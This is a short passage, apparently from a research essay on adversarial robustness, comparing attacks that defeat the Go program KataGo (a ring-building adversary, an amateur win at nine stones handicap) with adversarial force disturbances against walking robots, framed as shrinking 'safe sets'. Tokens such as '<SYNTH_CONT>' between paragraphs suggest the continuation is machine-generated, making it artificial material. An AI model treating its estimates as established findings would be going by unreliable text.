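As with exploitability, a trained adversary bounds this value from one side. The ring-building adversary's results at 4,096 visits put KataGo's worst-case chance of winning from the empty board at about 3 percent or less. If the safe set includes only positions where that chance is above one half, the empty board is outside it, so the adversary did not need to push KataGo out of the set. The defeats were still avoidable, since amateurs beat the adversary from the same empty board.

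For robots, the set depends on which disturbances we allow. As the force limit rises, the set shrinks, and at some limit it no longer includes normal walking. This limit plays the same role for continuing disturbances as the minimal fatal shock does for a single one. Shi and colleagues estimated it by lowering the allowed force until a robot could withstand its adversary. Their estimate is an upper bound, since a better adversary might succeed with less force.

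Go has no equivalent of a force limit, so there is no obvious way to measure the size of KataGo's set. The closest measure is a handicap, and Pelrine won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones.
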